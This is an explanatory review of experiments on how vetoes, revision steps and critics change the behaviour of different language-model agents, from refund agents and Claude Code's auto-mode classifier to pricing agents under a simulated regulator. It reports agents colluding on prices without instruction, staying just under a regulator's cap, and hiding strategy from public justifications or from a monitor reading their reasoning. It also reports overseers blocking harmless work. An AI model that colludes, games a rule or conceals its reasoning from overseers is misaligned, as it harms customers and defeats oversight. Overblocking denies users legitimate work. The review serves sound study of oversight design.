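# How the effects of vetoes and revision steps vary across language models

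## What vetoes and revision steps are, and how their effects are measured

Vetoes and revision steps are two kinds of check on the output of a language model, the type of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A veto stops a proposed output or action from taking effect. In a revision step, a model reconsiders the output and may change it. Developers use both where mistakes can have serious consequences, for instance in customer service or programming. Experiments that apply the same check to several models show that a step that helps one model can do nothing for another, or make its results worse. Researchers often test a check on only one or two models, so their findings may not hold for others.

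The overseen model is the model being checked. The overseer is whatever checks it, which may be another model, an ordinary program, a person, or the same model on a second pass. Some studies call the overseer a critic, a reviewer or a supervisor.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that regulators and researchers often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. They would reserve "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or during use, and "oversight" mainly for governance and review after the fact. Under these definitions, a veto counts as control and a log as oversight. Experimenters tend to use the terms more loosely. Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, a study of AI agents that set prices, use "oversight" for logging, revision and veto alike, which is more convenient for comparing them.

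### A wrong refund, logged, vetoed and revised

Suppose a customer returns a $60 pair of shoes bought with a credit card, and the shop's policy is to refund the same card. An AI agent, a language model that acts through software tools, handles the request and is about to put the $60 on a gift card. The model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and permissions and passes feedback to it. The agent can reach the payment system only through the harness, so the harness is the natural place to check the refund.

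With passive logging, the harness records the proposed refund and lets it go through to the gift card. Someone may read the log later and correct the refund, but logging changes nothing at the time. Experiments often use passive logging as the comparison condition because it records what the model does when nobody interferes.

With a veto, the overseer stops the refund, and the customer has so far received nothing. Whether that counts as a success depends on the task. *LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline case in which a veto was enough. A simulated customer demanded the cancellation and refund of a basic-economy booking that was uninsured and past the 24-hour cancellation window. The agent proposed the cancellation anyway. A program that compares proposed changes with the stored booking record blocked it, and the agent then explained the policy. The run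 got full marks because the correct outcome was an unchanged booking. In the shoe example, a veto prevents the wrong refund but doesn't produce the right one.

With a revision step, the overseer sends the proposal back, perhaps with a reason, and the agent tries again. The agent may then pick the right card, propose the gift card again, give up and pass the customer to a human, or change a detail that was already correct. In other designs, the overseer itself rewrites the output. Uddin and colleagues' program has separate verdicts: ALLOW runs the action unchanged, REVISE removes it and gives the model the rule it broke, and BLOCK refuses the request.

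Deployed systems often combine vetoes and revision steps. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier (here, a model that only permits or forbids actions) that checks the company's programming agent. When the classifier blocks an action it classifies as dangerous, the harness returns the denial to the agent with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and brings in the user. The classifier therefore vetoes the action, and returning the denial to the agent works more like a revision step for its plan.

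### Who checks, what they may do, and whether it binds

Reports of "adding a reviewer" tend to run together three separate design choices.

Code, a model or a person can do the checking. The overseer in the airline case was code, with 28 hand-written rules covering three industries and no further model calls. Such code is predictable, but it can only enforce written rules about facts the agent has already looked up. A model or a person can judge cases that no rule covers, but their errors can be less predictable.

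Oversight arrangements also differ in what the overseer may do. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets a human overseer approve an action, edit it, reject it with feedback, or answer a question the agent has asked. Under the human-oversight provisions of the EU's AI Act, given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, or stop the system. Two studies of "human review" could therefore easily give their reviewers quite different powers.

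A verdict is binding if it settles what happens, and advisory if the overseen model may ignore it. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) shows that the rule for making a verdict binding can change the final decision even when the reviewer's competence and wording are identical. A reviewer model wrote one review of a proposed decision, and Ali worked out the outcome of that review under two rules. Under the broad rule, whatever the reviewer recommended became the decision. Under the narrow rule, it did so only if the review contained a record, which a program could verify, that the proposal broke a protected constraint and that the replacement respected it. The narrow rule protects proposals that were already right. It also discards any improvement to a proposal that was permissible but second-best.

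### Counting what the step changed

An experimenter measures the effect of a step by running the same tasks with and without it. Each task then falls into one of four cells.

| | Fails with the step | Succeeds with the step |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails without the step** | still fails | recovery |
| **Succeeds without the step** | disruption | still succeeds |

A recovery is a case that fails without the step and succeeds with it, and a disruption is the reverse. Cases that have the same outcome with or without the step don't change the success rate.

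Let N be the number of tasks and p the failure rate without the step, so that pN tasks fail and (1 − p)N succeed. If the step recovers a share r of the failures, it adds prN successes. If it disrupts a share d of the successes, it takes away (1 − p)dN. Dividing by N gives the net effect, which is the success rate with the step minus the success rate without it:

net effect = p × r − (1 − p) × d

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, use this formula for agents that a critic interrupts mid-task. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, uses the same identity but calls recoveries "corrections" and disruptions "corruptions", and stresses that it is accounting and not a theory. The identity holds exactly on the tasks measured, but r and d may differ on other tasks or with another model.

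Even if they did, the net effect could change sign. For example, suppose two invented refund agents each face the same 100 requests and the same revision step, with r at 40% and d at 10% for both. The weaker agent initially gets 60 requests wrong. The step recovers 24 of them and disrupts 4 of the 40 it had right, so successes rise from 40 to 60. The stronger agent initially gets only 10 wrong. The step recovers 4 of them and disrupts 9 of the 90 it had right, so successes fall from 90 to 85, because this agent has many more successes to lose than failures to recover. With these rates, gains and losses cancel when an agent fails 20% of the time, and the step is worthwhile only for agents that fail more often. The same calculation gives the break-even point for other rates. Reitich calculates that r must be three times d to break even for a model that succeeds 75% of the time, and 19 times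 d for one that succeeds 95% of the time.

This pattern appears in real data from an older experiment. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had eleven models reconsider their own answers, and recorded the share of right answers each model kept (1 − d) and the share of wrong ones it corrected (r). On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-4 Turbo changed 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, while the smaller Llama3-8B-Instruct changed 8.3%. Yet GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, while Llama's rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. Llama corrected more of its wrong answers (44.9% against 23.9%), but much of the difference came from its lower initial accuracy. If GPT-4 Turbo had also started at 71.0%, with its own r and d, it would have gained nearly five points.

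The rates usually change as well. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution by another model, Mistral, to each of 500 arithmetic problems, and then swapped the two models' roles.

| Model that answers | Success without the step | Recoveries | Disruptions | Success with the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, given Mistral's solution | 83.8% | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 67.4% |
| Mistral, given Llama 3.2's solution | 34.6% | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 85.2% |

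Mistral had more failures to recover than Llama, recovered a larger share of them, and lost far fewer of its successes. Reitich ties these rates to the combination of tasks, instruction, information supplied and rule for success, so they should not be read as fixed traits of either model.

The counts are reliable only if both runs use the same tasks and the same definition of success, and the experimenter keeps the result for each task, because different counts can produce the same totals. Reitich takes a published result in which GPT-4, asked to revise its answers, went from 191 right out of 200 to 183. That loss of eight could come from eight disruptions and no recoveries, or from 17 disruptions and nine recoveries, in which case the model repaired every error it had made. Chance also affects the counts, because a model that samples its answers can pass a task on one run and fail it on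 the next even without a veto or revision step. *ReplayRCA* (2026) handles this with a placebo that replays the agent's own action.

### Catch rates and false alarms

Evaluating an overseer requires both its catch rate, the share of errors it flags, and its rate of false alarms, which are interventions on outputs or runs that were already right. Developers often describe an overseer by its catch rate alone, but an overseer that rejects every refund catches every wrong refund and also blocks every correct one.

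Anthropic gives both halves for its programming agent. A fast first filter, tuned to err towards blocking, stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous ones. Adding a slower stage, which reconsiders only what the filter flagged, cut false alarms to 0.4% and raised misses to 17%. Per 10,000 harmless actions, that is 40 needless blocks in place of 850. Judged by catch rate, the fast filter is the better overseer, and hardly anyone would want to work with it. (The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so they are rough.)

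In a later trial, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission prompts. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. A gap that large probably reflects a real difference in attention, especially since the testers got worse as sessions went on. But the comparison has no false-alarm rate for either side, so it cannot separate better judgement from a greater readiness to block. Operating logs don't solve this problem either. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which covers a filter for agents in commercial use, warns that a block rate mixes justified and unjustified blocks until somebody labels the cases.

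Catch and false-alarm rates describe the overseer's judgement, but r and d also depend on how the overseen model reacts and what the harness lets it do next. Vetoing the gift-card refund catches the error, but the customer still has no money. After a false alarm, the agent may find another way to finish, and Anthropic reports that in Claude Code it usually does, after a retry. A pass-or-fail count also misses some losses. In *AgentGuard* (2026), three reviewers examined 300 runs of a coding agent with guardrails and found 55 in which the intervention prevented harmless work that the agent could otherwise have finished.

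### What "varies across models" can mean

Effects vary in the mildest sense when they have the same direction in every model but differ in size. The method of Uddin and colleagues raised average success on a single attempt by 3.4 points with Kimi K2.5, 4.7 with GLM-5 and 7.3 with MiniMax M2.5. The method also gives the model an organized summary of the customer's records, so the gain can't be attributed to the blocking rules alone. A developer who had tested only Kimi would have underestimated the benefit for MiniMax but would still have been right to use the method.

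Effects of opposite sign are more serious, because a single decision about whether to use the step will then be wrong for some models. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested models on BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. Revising its own answers raised Olmo-3.1-32B's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points and lowered Llama-3.1-70B's by 1.1. Llama corrected more wrong answers than Olmo (122 against 96), but it also changed more right answers to wrong ones (159 against 40). Zhang did not run all the models under the same protocol, so part of the difference may come from the set-up.

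Rank reversal occurs when one intervention works better than another on one model but worse on a different model. Anto and Vazquez found a reversal in their simulated market, where the veto worked best on Claude Sonnet 4 and the revision step worked best on DeepSeek-Chat V3. Reversal can happen even when both interventions help on both models. In a hypothetical case, a veto adds 10 points on Claude and a revision step adds 4, while on DeepSeek the veto adds 2 and the revision step adds 6. A developer who tested only on Claude would then pick the wrong design for DeepSeek. Small gaps can also swap order by chance, so claims of reversal need statistical tests across models.

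Which model the experimenter changed also matters. Vasudev and colleagues kept the same critic and changed the agent it was paired with, and the effect ranged from about zero to a loss of 26 points. In Anthropic's trial, the commands stayed the same and the overseer changed. When models revise their own answers, as in the experiments by Zhang and by Yang and colleagues, changing the model changes both roles. A gap between two models could come from better first answers, sharper checking, or just a greater willingness to change an answer. Ali avoided some of this ambiguity by giving two reviewer models the same prepared proposals, so any difference in the reviews had to come from the reviewers.

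## A price regulator acting on three pricing agents

Anto and Vazquez tested three kinds of oversight by a regulator (passive logging, a revision step and a veto) on three models that set prices in a simulated market. The veto brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, and the revision step brought DeepSeek-Chat V3's prices below it. GPT-5.4 mini kept charging more than the competitive price under all three.

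The abstract on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, gives the direction of each result and two coefficients, but no prices, number of runs or exact rule for the regulator. It is therefore better evidence that the best form of oversight can differ between models than of how large the differences are.

### The market and its two reference prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had already found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that two language models selling against each other soon charge more than the competitive price, without any instruction to collude. In their market, two firms sell similar products for 300 rounds, and each firm has its own pricing agent. In every round, both agents set a price, and each customer buys from one firm or neither. Each agent then sees both prices and its own sales and profit. It doesn't know the demand formula and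 can't message its rival. A model keeps no memory between calls, so each agent writes notes, which the harness adds to its next prompt.

Each unit costs a firm 1 to make. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the number of units the first one sells is

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where the final 1 stands for customers who buy nothing. At the competitive price, about 1.47, neither firm can earn more in a round by changing its own price alone. The joint-monopoly price, about 1.92, is what a single owner of both firms would charge.

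At the joint-monopoly price, each firm earns about 34 a round instead of 22. But under the same formula, either firm can earn more by undercutting the other. If one stays at 1.92 and the other cuts its price to 1.66, the firm that cuts earns about 41 and its rival only 20. High prices therefore tend to last only if the agents expect a price cut to lower their later profits, for instance by starting a price war, or if they fail to find the profitable cut.

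Researchers usually report where prices settle on an index:

index = (average price − competitive price) / (joint-monopoly price − competitive price)

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) ran the same market with DeepSeek-V3.1 and measured an average price of 1.730 under one prompt. To three decimals, the competitive price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925, so the index is 0.257 / 0.452, or 0.57, a little over halfway from competition to monopoly. An index of zero means competitive prices, and a negative index means prices below them. Anto and Vazquez report coefficients on a "supracompetitive index" that their abstract doesn't define, but it is probably this index or a similar one.

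Some researchers use profits instead of prices in the formula, which can give a quite different result for the same runs. When Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.19. These averages give a price index of 0.71 and a profit index of 0.43. Two firms that both charged 1.79 throughout would have earned about 32.5 each, so the lower average profit reflects prices that varied between firms, rounds or runs.

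A high index doesn't prove collusion either. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that a cartel needs its members to respond to undercutting with price cuts that make it unprofitable, and prices alone can't show whether they would. But customers pay too much whether or not the agents are colluding, so the index still measures something a price regulator should care about.

### How the models price without a regulator

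Fish and colleagues used two prompts, and in both they told the agent to maximise long-run profit. In the profit prompt, they also warned it against actions that undermine profitability. In the undercutting prompt, they reminded it that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales.

GPT-4 charged more than the competitive price under both prompts, and its prices were higher under the profit prompt. When Garra gave the same two prompts to DeepSeek-V3.1, the model charged less than the competitive price on average under the undercutting prompt.

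GPT-4 followed the rival's last price more closely under the profit prompt, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so under the undercutting prompt.

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) put nine models into the two-seller market with no regulator and scored them on the profit index. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.98, almost the full monopoly profit, and GPT-5 reached 0.56. Five of the six open-source models scored below zero. Llama-3.1 8B came last at −2.2, so on average it sold below cost. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) also found that models differ in how readily they collude.

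These differences alone would make the effect of a price regulator vary. A veto on high prices has no effect in a market of Llama agents, because they don't set high prices, but it can have a large effect in a market of Claude agents. An experimenter has to know each model's prices under passive logging before attributing a difference to how the models respond to oversight. Anto and Vazquez included that condition, but the abstract doesn't report the prices.

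### What the regulator changed

The revision step was one-shot, so the agent had a single chance to reconsider its price.

| Model | Reported result | How the agent's notes treat the regulator's intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Veto brings it to the competitive price | As its own discovery about the market |
| DeepSeek-Chat V3 | Revision takes it past the competitive price | As a target to overshoot |
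| GPT-5.4 mini | Stays above the competitive price under every mode | As a wall to stay just under |

A veto on a price needs a fallback because a seller has to charge something in every round, whereas a shop can leave a vetoed refund unpaid. The regulator might ask for another price, restore the last permitted one, or set a price itself. If it set the competitive price, a veto would move the model's price to that level without any change in the model's behaviour. The abstract doesn't say which fallback the regulator used.

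If GPT-5.4 mini's prices were just under the regulator's cap but still above the competitive level, the cap must have been above the competitive level too. Claude Sonnet 4 would then have priced lower than the rule required, unless the fallback produced its low prices. That makes Claude's result more surprising than GPT-5.4 mini's, because one would expect an agent told to maximise profit to price just below the cap.

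The best mode for DeepSeek depends on the regulator's aim. Revision may well give the lowest prices, but a regulator that wants competitive prices should also count a price below the competitive level as a miss. If the veto left DeepSeek at an index of 0.1 and revision took it to −0.3, revision would give the lower price but the veto would be closer to the target. The rank reversal would then disappear when the modes are ranked by closeness to the target. This remains possible because the abstract doesn't include DeepSeek's result under the veto.

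Chance is another concern, because prices in these markets can differ a lot between runs of the same model. In a three-seller version of the market, Lee and Park ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 three times under one prompt, and the profit index averaged 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.69. With that much variation, a comparison based on a handful of runs could easily rank two forms of oversight in the wrong order. The abstract reports no test of whether the gap between veto and revision differs between models.

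### What the two coefficients could mean

Anto and Vazquez report coefficients of −0.89 for the veto and −0.46 for revision. Such coefficients normally give the change in the index from the baseline condition, which here is presumably passive logging. They appear in brackets directly after the statement about GPT-5.4 mini, which suggests that they belong to that model, but the abstract doesn't rule out a regression that pools all three models.

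If these figures are GPT-5.4 mini's own, the veto lowered its index by 0.89 but left it above zero, so the index must have started above 0.89, close to the joint-monopoly price. The veto would also have lowered the index almost twice as much as revision did, though neither brought it to zero. "Stays above the competitive price" would then describe a large improvement that fell short of the competitive price, rather than a lack of response to the regulator.

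If the coefficients are pooled, they say little about any single model. The following numbers are invented, but their averages match the published coefficients.

| | Change in index with veto | Change in index with revision |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.95 | −0.20 |
| Model B | −0.62 | −0.90 |
| Model C | −1.10 | −0.28 |
| Average | −0.89 | −0.46 |

The average in the bottom row favors the veto, but the veto is the wrong choice for Model B. More runs of the same three models would make the average more precise, but choosing by it would still be wrong for Model B.

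### The "theory of the rule"

Anto and Vazquez propose that the models differ because each agent forms its own "theory of the rule". They infer these theories from regularities in the agents' notes. This is plausible because an agent's notes are part of the prompt for its next price. An agent may well try 1.69 if its notes record that the regulator blocks prices above 1.70, but if they record only that lower prices have worked well, it has no reason to stop at 1.69.

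The explanation is also easy to fit after the fact. With three models and a separate theory for each, some description of the notes would probably have matched almost any pattern of prices. The explanation would be more convincing if it predicted something new. If the regulator raised the cap, GPT-5.4 mini's price should rise to just below the new cap, while Claude Sonnet 4's should barely move. If the regulator withdrew, Claude's price should stay low for longer, because in its notes Claude attributes its price to the market rather than the regulator.

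An experimenter could also change the notes directly. Fish and colleagues reset their GPT-4 runs to an earlier round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes, and let it set the price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the joint-monopoly markup over cost. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. So the content of the notes affects the price, although the effect in a single round is small and erasing the other notes may account for part of it. The equivalent test here would be to give Claude's notes to GPT-5.4 mini after a veto and check whether its price fell further. No such test appears in the abstract.

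DeepSeek's overshooting may be due less to a theory about the regulator than to a simpler problem, general difficulty in finding a profitable price. Before choosing a model, Garra checked whether several candidates could find a good price as the only seller. DeepSeek-V3 failed and DeepSeek-V3.1 passed. These results support the simpler explanation if DeepSeek-V3 is the model that Anto and Vazquez call DeepSeek-Chat V3.

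### Private notes, public justification and a flag

A regulator that knew an agent's theory could choose oversight to suit it. Anto and Vazquez looked for the theory in three channels: the agent's private notes, its public justification for its price, and a structured flag (a fixed field where the agent discloses information about itself).

They distinguish two ways these channels fail. In the first, which they call cosmetic compliance, the notes contain a strategy that the public justification leaves out. For example, the notes might read "cap is 1.70, stay at 1.69" while the justification covers only costs and demand. A regulator with access to the notes would see the difference. In the second, the notes don't reveal the strategy either. The notes might contain only "1.69 works, keep it", which is equally consistent with staying under a cap and with having found a good price.

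The flag was the cleanest channel across the three models, but no single channel reliably showed which theory an agent had formed. Anto and Vazquez attribute this to the agent writing each channel for its own purposes and not for an auditor. This is a problem for their own explanation, because they infer the theories from the notes. A pattern across many rounds may be informative even if a single note isn't, but it needs to be checked against something outside the text, such as a change in the cap.

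Lee and Park ran a check like this without a regulator. They extracted the cause-and-effect claims in each agent's reasoning, such as the rival's price influencing its own, and tested statistically which of these influences appeared in the market data. GPT-5's reasoning matched the data most closely, scoring 0.94 out of 1, yet it still earned more than competitive profits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one of the poorest matches, but its stated intentions fitted its prices better than any other model's, and it priced cooperatively when it wrote about cooperating. An auditor would therefore have a good chance of catching Claude by looking for cooperative language, but would miss GPT-5 by looking for inaccurate reasoning.

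*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes experiments that steered the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 agents towards very collusive or very competitive prices. Another model that read the reasoning could not detect the difference. The paper concludes that regulators should certify pricing agents based on how the agents behave in representative markets. Applying this to vetoes and revision steps means measuring prices under each one for each model.

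### Penalties, a third seller and a written ban

Other experimenters have changed the agent's instructions, profits or competitors instead of its decision. Garra tried all three on DeepSeek-V3.1, with seven runs for each prompt and intervention.

| Intervention | Price index, profit prompt | Price index, undercutting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.24 | −0.04 |
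| Payoff penalty | 0.08 | −0.09 |
| Third seller | −0.37 | −0.57 |

The warning told agents that an antitrust regulator was watching and might penalise sustained high prices. It helped under the profit prompt, but most of those runs still ended above the competitive price.

In every round, the payoff penalty reduced each seller's profit by a detection probability multiplied by a running total of the seller's overcharges, in which older overcharges gradually counted for less. The probability rose when prices had been high over the previous 25 rounds. With Garra's settings, two sellers that held the joint-monopoly price would each keep about 17 a round after the penalty, less than the 22 they could earn at the competitive price. The agents saw only their reduced profits, and Garra found no clear evidence in their notes that they had recognised a regulator. Prices can therefore fall almost to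 the competitive level without the agents stating any theory of the rule.

Adding a third seller that charged a random price close to the old competitive level had the largest effect, although the index overstates the difference. The extra competitor lowers the two reference prices to 1.39 and 1.56 and narrows the gap between them, so the same change in price moves the index 2.6 times as far. The average price under the profit prompt was 1.33 with the third seller and 1.51 with the penalty. Regulators can also seldom add a competitor at will.

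Even on this one model, the warning lowered the index under one prompt and slightly raised it under the other, though with only seven runs the rise may be due to chance. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) similarly finds that the same base model can price competitively in one deployment and not in another, so a test has to cover the deployed system.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of regulation across several models. In its simulated Cournot market, firms chose how much of two products to make, and total output determined prices. Firms could collude by dividing the market, with each specialising in one product. The experimenters scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), according to how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the competitive level.

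One group of agents had a written ban on collusion in the prompt. Another had a "governance graph", a public rulebook that set out when a firm became active, warned, fined or suspended. A program monitored output and applied the rules. Fines took 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and suspension forced a firm's production to zero for several rounds. A firm's decision still took effect unless the firm was suspended, so the graph worked mostly through penalties rather than vetoes. In 90 runs, the program issued 427 fines and only 12 suspensions.

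| Models in the market | Score without regulation | Change with written ban | Change with governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | −0.80 | −1.67 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | +0.67 | −0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | −0.07 | −0.87 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | −0.13 | −1.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | +0.07 | −1.20 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | −0.20 | −1.33 |
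| Average | 3.10 | −0.08 | −1.28 |

The written ban changed the score by less than 0.1 overall, but the score fell by 0.80 with Grok-4 Fast and rose by 0.67 with GPT-5 Mini. The rise for GPT-5 Mini could still be chance, because each combination of models had only 15 runs under each condition and individual runs typically differed by about a point. The evidence of a consistent direction is much stronger for the governance graph, which beat both alternatives in all six rows.

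The size of that improvement is less certain, because the program punished firms for the same specialisation and concentration that determined the score. Agents could have learned to stay below the program's thresholds while colluding in some other way. Total profits fell from about 79,800 to 66,800 per run, but the fines account for part of that drop.

Penalties may work more consistently across models than caps do. A cap leaves the price just beneath it permitted and profitable, so the result depends on whether the agent looks for that price, as GPT-5.4 mini apparently did. A penalty that grows with the overcharge makes high prices less profitable however the agent interprets it. But this comparison involves different models, markets and measures, and none of these experiments applied both a veto and a fine to the same agents.

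## A critic that interrupts an agent during a task

A price regulator can judge each price as the agent sets it, but in longer tasks an agent may take a dozen actions before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. An overseer that steps in early therefore has to predict failure. Vasudev and colleagues trained a small critic to do this and let it interrupt three agents. The critic's predictions were good, but on one set of questions its interruptions lowered one agent's success rate by 26 points. The other two agents' rates fell by about two points each, which could be due to chance.

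### How the critic works

Vasudev and colleagues built the critic from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model. They trained it on 7,636 steps from earlier agent runs, each labelled by whether its run succeeded or failed.

The critic's predictions were scored by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the critic gives a random step from a failed run a higher risk of failure than a random step from a successful run. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The critic scored 0.94 overall, with 0.98 on runs by Qwen-3-8B, 0.97 on GLM-4.7 and 0.90 on MiniMax-M2.1. The test steps came from only 21 tasks, though none of these had appeared in training.

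A critic with a high AUROC may still not help when it interrupts an agent. It could score well just by recognising hard questions, without identifying which action was wrong or predicting whether the agent would do better on a second attempt.

When the critic put the risk of failure above 60%, the harness either rolled back the agent's last action or issued a warning, depending on the experiment. A rollback restored the environment and let the agent try again, so it combined a veto with a revision step. A warning let the action go ahead but told the agent that the critic expected failure and that it should reconsider. Each agent had 15 actions per task, and the critic could interrupt up to three times.

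Vasudev and colleagues ran both versions with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones, which they had rescaled to correct for overconfidence.

### Three agents on three sets of tasks

The experiment used 100 HotPotQA questions that require combining several facts, and 30 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing and other tool use. It also used 202 chores in ALFWorld, a simulated household. The critic was trained on data from HotPotQA and GAIA but not ALFWorld. The table gives average success rates in per cent, mostly over three runs.

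| Tasks and agent | No critic | Rollback, raw | Rollback, calibrated | Warning, raw | Warning, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotPotQA** | | | | | |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 49.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 34.7 | 36.7 |
| **GAIA** | | | | | |
| Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 31.1 |
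| MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
| **ALFWorld** | | | | | |
| Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 |

(For MiniMax's calibrated rollback on HotPotQA, the paper's summary table has 38.5, but the three runs it lists average 38.0.)

MiniMax's drop on HotPotQA and GAIA is far too large to be chance. Most of the other differences are harder to distinguish from chance. By the paper's calculation, the experiment could reliably detect effects of at least about 5 points on HotPotQA, 12 on GAIA and 4 on ALFWorld. On HotPotQA, calibrated rollback lowered Qwen's score by 2.3 points and GLM's by 1.6, so it didn't clearly harm either agent. The calibrated warning lowered Qwen's score by 7.3 points, which is a clear harm.

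The best result on ALFWorld was Qwen's gain of 2.8 points with the raw warning (p = 0.014). Vasudev and colleagues say they corrected for testing four versions of the intervention, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0125. If 0.014 is the uncorrected value, the gain narrowly misses that threshold.

There is little sign that the ranking of rollback and warning changes between agents. On HotPotQA, rollback did better than the warning for all three agents. On GAIA with calibration, rollback did better for two agents and the warning did better for GLM, but only by three runs out of 90.

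### Recoveries, disruptions and chance

Vasudev and colleagues also estimated how much rollback would help with perfect prediction, where the critic interrupts only the runs that would otherwise fail. Such a critic would disrupt no successful runs, so its whole gain would come from recoveries. If the estimate comes from the same runs as the actual result, subtracting the actual change from this gain gives the number of disruptions. For Qwen on HotPotQA, perfect prediction would add 7.7 points, while the real critic took away 2.3, so it must have disrupted 10 tasks per 100.

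| HotPotQA, calibrated rollback | Qwen-3-8B | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures without the critic, per 100 tasks | 43.0 | 29.7 | 36.0 |
| Recoveries, per 100 tasks | 7.7 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Disruptions, per 100 tasks | 10.0 | 6.3 | 30.0 |
| Recovery rate r | 18% | 16% | 11% |
| Disruption rate d | 18% | 9% | 47% |
| Extra successes from the better of two unaided runs | 11.0 | 6.7 | 11.0 |

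The agents differ much more in d than in r. With the critic, MiniMax failed nearly half the tasks it would otherwise have got right. These figures roughly match the ratios in the paper's text, 7.3 disruptions per recovery for MiniMax and 1.5 for GLM, but not a table in its appendix, which gives 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM, and 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax. By those counts, the critic would clearly help GLM and barely harm MiniMax, which contradicts the main results.

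The last row is a reminder that two runs of the same agent differ without any critic. If choosing the better of two runs adds 11 points for Qwen, then about 11 tasks in 100 fail on the first run and succeed on the second, and on average about as many go the other way. Qwen's 7.7 recoveries and 10 disruptions are no more than one would expect from simply running it again. The same is true of GLM. Only MiniMax's 30 disruptions stand out. (A smaller comparison in the paper puts the gain from choosing at 5 to 6 points for Qwen and GLM, in which case chance would explain less of their results.)

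Vasudev and colleagues also tested a silent version of the warning, in which the action goes ahead and the agent gets no message. By their description, this changes nothing for the agent, so it amounts to an accidental placebo. Yet Qwen scored 52.0% with it and 57.0% with no critic. A deliberate placebo, like the one in *ReplayRCA*, would show how much of this difference is due to chance.

Differences of this size are normal between runs of the same agent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran programming agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Depending on the agent, the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Setting the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next word, didn't remove the variation. The researchers calculate that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent,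 and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), a study of agents on scientific tasks, about 54% of the variance in scores was noise between runs.

### Why MiniMax lost so much more

Vasudev and colleagues attribute part of the gap to how often the critic interrupted. Calibration cut interruptions of GLM from 2.50 per task to 0.73, but interruptions of MiniMax only from 2.78 to 2.71. Frequency can't be the main reason, though, because with uncalibrated probabilities the critic interrupted GLM almost as often as MiniMax, and GLM still scored 70.3%, the same as with no critic.

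The agents' reactions to interruptions explain more. The share of MiniMax's HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. After an interruption, the agent often started searching, the critic interrupted the search too, and the agent ran out of actions before submitting anything. A harness that saved the agent's first answer and submitted it when the actions ran out might prevent much of this loss, but Vasudev and colleagues didn't test one.

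On HotPotQA, every disruption identified was on a task that the agent, left alone, got right in its first step or two. For example, Qwen working alone immediately gave the correct Cantonese slang term for Westerners, "gweilo". After three interruptions from the critic, it answered in Chinese characters, which counted as wrong. On a yes-or-no question about two novelists, one interruption led it to submit a line of code instead of "yes".

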